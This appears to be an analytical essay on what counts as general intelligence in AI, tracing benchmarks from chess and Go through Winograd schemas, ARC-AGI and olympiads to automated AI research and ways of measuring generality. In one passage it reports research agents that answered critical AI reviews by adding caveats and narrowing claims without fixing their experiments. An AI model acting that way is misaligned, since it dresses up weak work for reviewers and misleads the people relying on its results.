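Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a person needs general abilities to become good at chess, but a machine can take shortcuts. Newell was right about how people play but wrongly assumed that this was the only way to play.

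### Go, and one method for three games

Two months after Kasparov's defeat, George Johnson wrote in the *New York Times* that if a computer beat a human Go champion, it would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. He quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who thought such a win might take a hundred years.

Speed alone was not enough for Go, and *Learning to Play* explains that nobody had written down good rules for evaluating a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from records of human games and from playing against itself. In March 2016, less than nineteen years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1.

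AlphaZero, its successor, used no human games at all. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules of each game and had it repeat four steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. A search explores likely continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. This produces better move probabilities than the network's own.
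3. The program plays both sides of a game this way and records who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities closer to those from the search.

The network started by playing at random. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, and in a 100-game match the finished program won 28 games and drew the other 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its search was far more selective. The same method, with almost the same settings, beat the best program at shogi (Japanese chess) and an earlier version of AlphaGo.

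*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. That is true of the method, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so they built three narrow systems.

AlphaZero is also an unusually clear example of skill gained through a huge amount of practice. Training took 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions. A person studying one position a second without sleeping would need 91 years. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, which it could do because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and always determine the winner.

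### Trophies, suitcases and common sense

Board games have fixed rules, so a test of everyday knowledge might have been harder for a narrow system to pass. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) proposed such a test in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. It uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," and the program has to say what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

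Because the two versions are almost identical, tricks based on word order or on which words often appear together should be right only half the time. Levesque and colleagues called the test "Google-proof", meaning access to a huge amount of English text would probably not help much. They claimed that a program would have to work out what was going on in the sentence to do better than guessing.

The best program at a 2016 contest scored 58%, according to *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a web page about the test, and nobody won a prize. In 2018 a system scored 57.1% on the original questions, which *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) calls the first result better than chance. Scores rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

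The winner was RoBERTa, a language model trained on large amounts of text and then on about 44,000 similar problems. It was less narrow than Deep Blue because its knowledge of English was useful for other tasks, but it had still been trained for the test. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88.3% without this extra training, though some of the questions had appeared in its training data.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) concluded that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for common sense, let alone intelligence. Davis and his co-author Morgenstern had helped propose the test, and had assumed that a system able to use the knowledge in it would know much more and could learn the rest.

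Several colleagues had warned them. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that clever engineers would find brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. He was right, though he had been wrong about chess in 1979. Ed Hovy, a specialist in language technology, said that handling this kind of sentence was the sort of problem a smart graduate student could solve with the right resources. Vid Kocijan, who built the system that reached 72.5%, was a graduate student at the time.

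### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, to prevent developers from raising scores by adding training data or built-in knowledge. In 2019 he doubted that any machine-learning technique of the time could solve the test. On the learning account, narrow systems should therefore do badly on it.

The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in 2020 the winner of a contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the hidden ARC puzzles. The winning program tried huge numbers of combinations of simple hand-written operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, until one fitted the puzzle's examples. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5% using *test-time training*, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in each new puzzle before the network answers it.

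Two very small systems also did surprisingly well. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises a draft answer and solved 45% of the test puzzles with only 7 million parameters. CompressARC solved 20% with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, looking for the shortest description that fits. This takes about twenty minutes per puzzle on one graphics card.

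CompressARC learns from two or three examples with no earlier experience, but it can only solve grid puzzles. This is a problem for anyone who equates generality with efficient learning. Chollet's definition can deal with it because his formula averages over all the tasks in scope. By that definition, efficiency on one kind of task doesn't make a system general, however well the designer has excluded practice.

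General models made the remaining gains. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 88%, at roughly $4,500 a puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, about as well as the two people who had tried the hidden puzzles, although the models and the people did not solve the same set.

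The test therefore separated narrow systems from general ones better than chess or the Winograd sentences had. It was less successful at preventing developers from preparing their models for it. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* warns that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how well their training covers a subject. Models that had mastered these puzzles did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared.

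### Where general models overtook specialists

The central-ability forecast seems more accurate for translation. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible because a machine would need the knowledge in an encyclopedia. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child's toys. A translator has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Translating the trophy sentence into French poses the same problem, because French uses *il* for a trophy and *elle* for a suitcase.

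For decades the best translation systems did nothing but translate. But in the 2024 contest at the Conference on Machine Translation, human judges put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general chatbot model, in the top group for most of the eleven language pairs. A language model that the company Unbabel had trained further for translation did almost as well. Bar-Hillel expected broad knowledge to help with translation, and it evidently does, but he did not expect a machine to have it.

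OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised model with a more general one. The specialised model was a version of o1 with extra training for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. It wrote thousands of candidate programs, used a strategy designed by OpenAI's engineers to choose which to submit, and scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. The later, more general o3 scored 396 on the same problems without that strategy, above the gold-medal line of about 360. By September 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models had solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest.

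AI systems for mathematics changed in much the same way between 2024 and 2025. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, DeepMind used two specialised systems. AlphaProof combined a language model with the AlphaZero method and wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

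A year later, a version of Google's Gemini with a mode called Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the contestants' time limits.

These results don't show that a generalist beats a specialist with the same resources, the comparison that matters for Goldfeder and colleagues' argument. The newer models were larger or had more training, and Google had given Gemini extra practice on mathematical proofs. In chess, the strongest players are still dedicated programs.

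In 1958 Friedberg, an early machine learning researcher, made a more cautious forecast, which *On the Measure of Intelligence* quotes. He wrote that if people wanted a machine to translate, do mathematics with imagination or practise a profession, they would have to either reduce the work to exact instructions or build a machine that could do it without such instructions. Developers took the second route in all three fields, sometimes with narrow systems and sometimes with general ones.

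| Task | Forecast | What solved it | How narrow the solver was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958: close to the core of human intellect. Hofstadter, 1979: only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone | Deep Blue, 1997, by fast search and built-in knowledge | Very narrow: played only chess |
| Go | Johnson, 1997: a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing | AlphaGo, 2016, then AlphaZero, 2017, by self-play | Very narrow: one game for each trained copy |
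| Winograd schemas | Levesque and colleagues, 2012: need an understanding of the situation | RoBERTa, 2019: 90.1% | In between: broad training on text, then practice on this task |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Chollet, 2019: out of reach for the machine learning of the time | GPT-5.2 Pro, 2025: 90.5%; Claude Opus 5, 2026: 97.5% | General; a specialised entry reached 53.5% in 2024 |
| Translation | Bar-Hillel, 1960: needs encyclopedic knowledge, so machines cannot do it well | Specialised systems, then models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 2024 | General at the top, alongside a specialised language model |
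| Programming contests | Friedberg, 1958, on professions: exact instructions or a machine that can do without them | o3, 2025: gold-medal score | General; a specialised 2024 model was average |
| Olympiad mathematics | Friedberg, 1958, on mathematics: the same choice | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024: silver; Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model, 2025: gold | Narrow in 2024, general in 2025 |

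The central-ability forecast was clearly wrong about chess and Go, and the Winograd result also counts against it. The other four cases are compatible with it but don't confirm it, since broad training may only have been the easiest way to get enough knowledge and practice. The breadth account did not fail in any of these cases, but it predicted very little, because it allows for a narrow system to solve any single task and gives no way to tell which tasks will be solved that way.

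The learning account explains the most. Deep Blue's developers supplied knowledge, AlphaZero generated its own practice, and narrow systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for longer. But after any success, anyone can say that the developers must have supplied enough practice. To make a forecast, they have to say beforehand how much practice a task needs and whether anyone could supply it.

### Do critics keep changing the test?

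AI researchers have long complained that critics say a task requires intelligence until a machine does it, then say it never did. The historian Pamela McCorduck described "a chorus of critics" who responded to each success, from playing good checkers to solving simple informal problems, by saying that it wasn't thinking. Reed, whom Chollet also quotes, observed that people would think him very bright if he beat the world chess champion, but that they stop calling a machine intelligent once they know how it works.

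Chollet replies that these complaints confuse the process of intelligence with its products, such as Deep Blue. In his view, the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is the ability to acquire other skills across a wide range of tasks.

He is right about Deep Blue, because neither it nor the copy of AlphaZero trained on chess could do the other things that people had associated with chess. But critics can abuse this reply by treating every success as proof that the test was flawed, since then no success could count in a machine's favour.

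A standard for general intelligence is different from a test that is supposed to indicate whether a program meets it. Hofstadter's standard in 1979 was a program with wide interests that could talk about poetry. He expected skill at chess to indicate such a program, but it didn't. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him as later saying, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" By then he had abandoned the test but kept the standard. He still had an obligation to tell his readers that his forecast had failed.

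Objections also deserve more weight if someone made them before the result. Hofstadter and Hovy had objected to the Winograd schemas before language models did well on them, but Levesque and colleagues had not. They had called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of words could give the right answers to Winograd's original example. After language models did well, two of those colleagues, Davis and Morgenstern, accepted that the test had not measured what they hoped. They changed their minds openly and gave reasons, and the alternative was to declare that RoBERTa had common sense.

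The complaint is strongest for ARC-AGI-1. Chollet designed it to measure the acquisition of new skills, so supporters of AI systems can fairly ask why success on it doesn't count. ARC Prize says it does count for something. *ARC Prize 2025* credits reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, but holds that they fall well short of AGI. It is reasonable to replace a test that no longer separates the best systems, as long as the old results still count for as much as they did before.

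### Tasks that machines have not mastered

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that people should consider general intelligence less feasible because programs had mastered chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and much of driving without becoming general. But a narrow program may have been the easier way to do each job. A reader also pointed out that evolution had not produced separate species for chemical engineering and programming. People learn both with the same kind of brain. The rise of language models has since made the post's inference look even weaker.

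The feeling that a task requires general intelligence is poor evidence that it does, because the feeling comes from how people do the task. It is more useful to consider how much practice developers can give a system and whether they can check its results. *ARC Prize 2025* similarly proposes that reasoning models can reliably automate a kind of task if the training data covers the necessary knowledge and there is a way to verify the answer. Programming contests meet both conditions, since the web contains a lot of code and a computer can run each solution against test cases.

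A narrow system could probably master choosing the settings for a hospital scanner, even if experts need years to learn it, because a computer could simulate millions of scans and score how sharp each image is. Deciding how to merge two hospital departments whose staff distrust each other doesn't allow that kind of practice. Each merger is different, the results take years, and people will disagree about whether it worked. A system would therefore have to learn from a few cases or apply what it had learned elsewhere.

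All seven tasks in the table are much more like the scanner, although translation is harder to score than the rest. Researchers chose most of them because they had clear answers or winners, so the record is a biased sample. It is good evidence that narrow systems can master difficult tasks when practice is plentiful and feedback is quick, but weak evidence about work where both are scarce, including the open-ended parts of scientific research. A machine that did such work well would be better evidence of efficient learning than another game champion, unless its developers had first found a way to simulate the work.

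## What an uneven or specialised system can do in large projects

Scientific research consists of many tasks, such as choosing a question, designing experiments, running them and judging the results. A system that does most of these very well but can't do the others might save years if people do those, or it might be almost useless. Much of the debate concerns AI research, because a system that could do all of it could help build its own successors.

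### Many projects or every step of one

The LessWrong post *Horizontal vs vertical generality* distinguishes two ways a system can be general. *Horizontal generality* is the ability to contribute to many different projects, and *vertical generality* is the ability to complete a project efficiently with little outside help.

A reply below the post suggests how to measure horizontal and vertical generality. Horizontal generality is the number of projects on a list that a system can contribute to. The reply lists three: inventing and deploying a profitable AI system, building a skyscraper, and forming a cat that catches mice and raises kittens. A calculator can contribute to the first two, so it scores 2, while a cat scores 1. Vertical generality is the share of a single project's mental subtasks that a system can do, which excludes physical work such as pouring concrete. If a skyscraper required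 200 calculations and decisions and a calculator could handle 20 of them, the calculator's vertical generality for that project would be 10%.

One reader imagined an AI that could do everything OpenAI's research department does, without human help, but couldn't drive a car, use a spoon or follow a video. It would have complete vertical generality in AI research but little horizontal generality. Another reader objected that even this AI would rely on people for electricity and hardware, unless it could earn money and hire them. The first replied that a cat also depends on air and water it doesn't make. The AI's vertical generality score therefore depends on what counts as part of the project, just as coverage of the operation-input table depends on how the operations are divided.

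Counting subtasks also ignores how much each one matters. Choosing the question might be one of a hundred subtasks in a research project, but a bad choice can make the other 99 a waste of time.

### A collection of specialised services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that every step of a project can be automated without a single system that does them all. He divides AI development into tasks such as choosing components and training methods, combining them into a design, training the resulting system for a particular job and revising it after tests. Specialised tools can take over these tasks one at a time. He expects people to move from technical work towards describing what they want and evaluating the results. As the tools help build better tools, the technology improves faster, although no program rewrites itself.

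Drexler calls the end point *comprehensive AI services*. The collection is general because one of its services develops new ones. If a hospital needed software to schedule surgeries and none existed, the development service would build it. The scheduling software would not need the ability to build AI systems.

He also expects this arrangement to make errors easier to catch, because developers can test each component separately, compare rival designs and have independent systems look for faults in a proposal.

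Drexler largely accepts the objection that a service able to develop any other service would itself need to be very general. He says that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" means effectively the same as "general" in AGI, but he claims that no single autonomous agent has to have all the abilities. By Chollet's standard, the services together could be generally intelligent if they developed new services efficiently.

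Companies now often use one large model for many services. Drexler's scheme allows this, but it weakens his argument about errors, because a model that reviews an experiment it designed may miss the same problems both times.

### General intelligence as a threshold

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, argues that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, and that systems without it cannot make real intellectual progress. The essay compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program given enough time and memory. A computer that falls just short of Turing-completeness can't make up for it with speed. Similarly, the essay argues, a mind either can form and use entirely new kinds of concept or is limited to a fixed stock.

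In the discussion below the essay, its author imagines someone who has forgotten noughts and crosses, hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. The person would win easily, because people can work out good moves from the rules without practice. The author doubts that a language model can do this. If a prompt states that the nonsense word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus "vulpnftj", a model answers 2, which the essay explains as filling in a ready-made template for variables. On this view, a model with enough templates could handle almost anything people have already thought of, but it could not produce a new kind of idea. The essay concludes that an AI research assistant would either contribute nothing new or be a full general intelligence, with all the dangers that brings.

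A reader pointed out that even extremely simple machines are Turing-complete, and that progress beyond that point comes from more memory and better programs. General intelligence might have a similarly low threshold, in which case AI systems may have crossed it long ago. The reader also noted that planning, language and strategic games had each seemed to need a general core until engineers built systems that handled them separately.

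The author replied that people can understand everything from animal behaviour to quantum mechanics, which would be surprising if they had only a fixed set of concepts. The reader attributed this range to language and culture, which let people build on earlier generations' discoveries. The author thought language and culture depended on crossing the threshold. Neither persuaded the other, and the evidence they discussed fits both explanations.

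The threshold view is hard to test because, as the essay accepts, a weak general intelligence would behave much like an advanced system without it. A model that mastered an invented game might only be combining strategies from similar games. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions, which is close to the noughts-and-crosses example, but a defender of the threshold view could reply that it had practised on similar games. The essay says that inventing a new field of science would be definitive proof, but this test is too demanding to be useful because very few people could pass it.

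### Closing one gap at a time

On the gradual view, a system becomes more useful with each gap its developers close, rather than suddenly becoming useful at some threshold. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, took a similar position in its review of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research. It objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI research could speed up before full automation.

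In *AI in Science*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide scientific research into stages and find the same unevenness, with AI helping more at some stages than at others. They describe design tools such as AlphaFold as strong, and the gains from tools for generating questions as subtler. They also expect AI's returns to differ between biology, which has plenty of data, and physics, which has few anomalies to investigate.

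CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing results is useful, but it doesn't require the model to decide what to study or which experiments to run.

The claim that each improvement adds some capacity is easy to accept, because the amount could be very small. How much a project gains depends on which steps remain and whether anyone corrects the mistakes.

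### What gaps and errors cost

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and AI makes 90 weeks of the work ten times faster but doesn't help with the other ten. The accelerated work now takes nine weeks and the rest still takes ten, so the project takes 19 weeks and is about 5.3 times faster (100 ÷ 19). This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, which describes the limit on how much a process can gain from speeding up only part of it.

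| Share of work at the old speed | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The last few gaps matter much more when everything else is very fast. Reducing the unaccelerated share of the work from 10% to 1% less than doubles the project's speed if the rest is ten times faster, but it makes the project ten times faster if the rest takes no time. Someone can therefore hold the gradual view and still expect a sharp acceleration near the end.

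The calculation assumes that somebody can do the remaining 10%. If nobody can, the project never finishes. In research, even if machines cannot have new ideas, people can supply the ideas and use machines for the rest. This is a problem for the threshold essay's claim that lesser systems are no use in research. To rule out a large gain, the essay would also have to show that the routine work takes little time or that people can't separate it from the thinking.

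It also assumes that the faster work doesn't create more of the slow work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. If the extra output doubled the slow part from ten weeks to twenty, the project would take 29 weeks and be only about 3.4 times faster.

Errors can also accumulate over a long project. If a project has ten steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is

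0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of completing a project is about 60% for ten steps and 0.6% for 100. These figures assume that errors are independent, that any error ruins the project and that nobody corrects them. If a reviewer catches and repairs four out of five errors, each step is right 99% of the time, and the chance of completing the project rises to 90% for ten steps and 37% for 100.

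Errors with a common cause affect large projects differently. A system that completely misunderstands one project in twenty and does the others perfectly also gets each step right 95% of the time, but it completes 95% of its projects, however long they are. Having the system check its own work would probably not help much with the remaining 5%.

Drexler relies on independent services to catch errors. The threshold essay treats staying on course through a long task as part of general intelligence, so it gives little reason to expect systems below the threshold to recover from a bad plan. On the gradual view, error correction is another ability that developers can improve.

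### Two research papers by AI agents

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could complete a whole research project. The study used the central questions of two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the findings. Four of the papers' authors also co-authored the study. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for.

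The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, web access and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors reviewed the results as they would conference submissions. They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, but did none of the engineering for the papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

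The agents failed mainly through poor judgement. They began with hypotheses similar to the original authors', then rejected them after small, weak experiments. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

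The agents could also send their drafts to AI reviewers, including a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. These reviewers found many of the problems that the human experts later raised, and the copy never recommended accepting a paper. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the experiments.

This is evidence against a simple version of Drexler's position. The agents had tools for searching, programming, running experiments and criticism, but they couldn't combine them into good research. They couldn't decide which criticism mattered most or when to start again. Drexler counts coordination as one of his services, but this experiment suggests it may be one of the hardest to provide. It also shows why the reliability calculation needs a reviewer who notices errors and gets them fixed.

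The threshold view would predict the contrast between good engineering and poor research. But some of the failures, such as leaving money unspent and ignoring a page limit, don't seem to come from lacking a special faculty, and better training might fix them. The agents also produced minor findings that interested the original authors. For example, training a model on the style of harmful answers alone did not lead to broader misbehaviour. The results fit the gradual view at least as well, since the agents did much of the project but fell short on judgement. However, the experiment did not measure how much time they would have saved a researcher who supplied the missing judgement.

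Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The result is somewhat less likely to be peculiar to Opus 4.8, because nearly all the same failures appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

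### What companies report about their own research

Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

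In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of it, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. Anthropic derived the figures from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models for the ratings. Outsiders can't easily check the figures, and the models may overrate work done by AI.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Suppose the percentages refer to working time, and that AI makes the 26% of work it leads ten times as fast, the 64% it collaborates on twice as fast, and the remaining 10% no faster. The work would then take 2.6% + 32% + 10% = 44.6% of the original time, so research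 would be about 2.2 times as fast. If the collaborative work were no faster, research would be only about 1.3 times as fast. The index doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

Staff opinion may not settle the question either. METR found that an earlier Anthropic employee survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to estimate such effects accurately.

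If the ratings are roughly right, the rapid rise supports the gradual view, because Claude took on much more of the work without reaching full autonomy anywhere. The figures are also compatible with Drexler's expectation that people will move towards setting tasks and evaluating results, although Anthropic uses a general model and he emphasised specialised tools. The threshold view allows for Claude leading work that is mostly engineering, so the figures count against it only if that work includes original research.

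OpenAI made a related claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

If the claim is accurate, such a system could save researchers a lot of time even though it still needs their direction. That favours the gradual view, but it provides little evidence about the threshold, because a well-defined task doesn't require the system to choose what to investigate.

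Anthropic's predictions for the next stage require AI systems with far fewer gaps in what they can do. In one of its scenarios, as The Decoder describes it, people still control the direction of research while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did its share of the work instantly, a hundredfold gain would require that no more than 1% of the original work stay at human speed, and a thousandfold gain no more than 0.1%. If choosing questions and judging results still took people 5% of the original time, the gain could not exceed twentyfold.

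## How the choice of concept changes the assessment of one system

Buyers and regulators often have to judge an AI system before they know which projects it will work on. Many start from an average score, which mixes capability with generality. Plotting the system's success rate against task difficulty separates the two and gives a measure of generality that doesn't depend on how other systems perform.

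### Three systems with the same average

Suppose three systems each solve half the tasks in a test. The tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 10, with equally many at each level. System A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. System B solves half the tasks at every level. System C solves every task above difficulty 5 and none below it.

On this measure, capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. A and C each score 5 × 1 = 5, and B scores 10 × 0.5 = 5.

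Generality depends on where the successes lie. Let H be the average difficulty of the tasks a system solves. If it solves everything up to some limit and nothing beyond, H is exactly half its capability. A higher H means that it solves some hard tasks while failing easier ones. The *spread* measures this excess:

spread = √(capability × (2H − capability)),

and generality is 1 ÷ spread.

| System | Capability | H | Spread | Generality |
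|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all the easier tasks | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite |
| B: half of everything | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C: all the harder tasks | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

A system that solved everything up to difficulty 10 would be as general as A and twice as capable. The formula Dhar and colleagues suggested would rate it as less general than A, so this measure improves on theirs.

If A solves a task of difficulty 4, a user can count on it to solve every easier task, but B may solve a task of difficulty 4 and still fail easier ones.

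Researchers applied the measure to letter-series puzzles, in which the solver works out how a sequence continues, and compared 48 people with 12 computer programs. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that advanced by regular steps but failed on simple ones with other patterns.

The measure needs a scale of difficulty that applies to every task. For letter series, the researchers used the amount of computation needed to find the rule. It is much harder to say whether calming an angry customer is more difficult than fixing a program. If human success rates set the scale, long multiplication is hard and recognising a cup is easy, but a scale based on computation would reverse the order. The measure also ignores subject matter, so B gets the same score whether it fails at random or solves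 all the reading tasks and none of the maths.

### General over which tasks, and on what budget?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a system's generality as its average performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, within a stated budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tool use. Dhar and colleagues' average uses a distribution in the same way but has no budget.

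Majumdar's definition of AGI also requires a system to learn within a task and accurately estimate its own chance of success, among other requirements. All of these are relative to the same distribution and budget.

Calling a system "general" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the tasks. Any system that scores higher on one task than on another will pass a test of only the first task and fail a test of only the second if the pass mark lies between the two scores.

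Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can reverse the assessment. Suppose a system must succeed on 95% of tasks and currently fails 4%. Moving 1.1% of the weight onto tasks it fails raises its failure rate to about 5.1%, so it no longer qualifies. But the proof guarantees a reversal only for changes larger than the permitted failure rate, here 5%. A system that failed none of the current tasks would still qualify after a 4% shift, so small changes matter much more for a system that has only just passed.

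Across all possible distributions of tasks, a system's lowest average score is its score on its worst task, because one distribution contains only that task. No real system is therefore general across all distributions. This has limited practical importance because nobody's work consists entirely of the one task a system can't do.

### GPT-6 Astra under each account

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked whether several families of definition support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the performance-based family did. Definitions based on human mental abilities or skill acquisition did not, and the result for the economic family was undecided without evidence of AI replacing workers. One person chose and scored the definitions. The evidence was from 2024 and 2025,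 so newer models need a fresh assessment.

GPT-6 Astra is a useful case because its results vary so much from test to test, though GPT-6.2 Astra is newer.

On the operations account, Astra covers many rows of the table. According to OpenAI, it can fill in web forms, update customer records, organise calendars, research a topic online, draft summaries, analyse scientific data, plot charts, and build and test websites. These examples involve text, data or a computer screen, so they provide little evidence of whether it can perform the same operations on a recording or a stream of sensor readings. A high score elsewhere can't provide that evidence. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads one broad index, accepts only text and images and produces only text, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

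Someone who counts tasks would look at scores on unlike tests. The Next Web (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol using OpenAI's figures.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard maths) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 | 33% |
| Science workflows | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 | 54% |

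Maths shows the smallest gain in points but the largest proportional drop in failures, so where Astra improved most depends on which measure is used. Vellum points out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

The scoring rule also affects the assessment. If a test of computer use such as OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit, a model that completes eight of the ten steps in every task scores 80% without finishing any of them. Such a model may be useful to someone who can do the last two steps, but not to someone who wants the job done unattended.

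Astra did less well on broader measures. The company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, from noze, notes that OpenAI's own tables rank the model fourth on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. MindStudio, another company, reported that Astra's composite score was level with GPT-5.6 Sol's and below Claude Fable 5.1's.

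Artificial Analysis later released a new version of its index with different tests. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports scores of 57 for Astra and 49 for Fable 5.1. The models' settings may also have changed, but new tests can reverse a ranking even if neither model has improved.

On the learning account, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence that it learns short, unfamiliar games efficiently, but it may not learn as well over several weeks.

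A general factor describes a population of models, so Astra doesn't have one of its own. We can only check whether its scores fit the pattern found in other models. A model that leads in advanced maths but comes last on expert questions fits poorly. However, the comparison included only leading models, and scores correlate less strongly when all the models are good. Judging the fit would require testing Astra and dozens of weaker and stronger models on the same varied tests.

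Those who deny that any intelligence is general could accept all these results and call Astra a broad specialist. They would ask whether it beats specialised systems with the same resources. OpenAI offers a separate model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This may be a specialist doing better, but it could also reflect fewer restrictions on what the model will do.

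| Account | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Many operations on many inputs | Broad for text and computer screens | The same operations tested on sound, video and sensor readings |
| Success across many tasks | Broad, but very uneven | Human scores on the same tasks, with full completion counted separately, and tests of lasting memory |
| Efficient learning | Strong on short games | New formats, and learning over weeks |
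| General factor | Undecided | Scores for many models on one varied set of tests |
| No intelligence is general | A broad specialist | Comparison with specialised systems on equal resources |
| Success up to a given difficulty | Undecided | Success rates at each level of difficulty in every subject |

### Which tasks to sample

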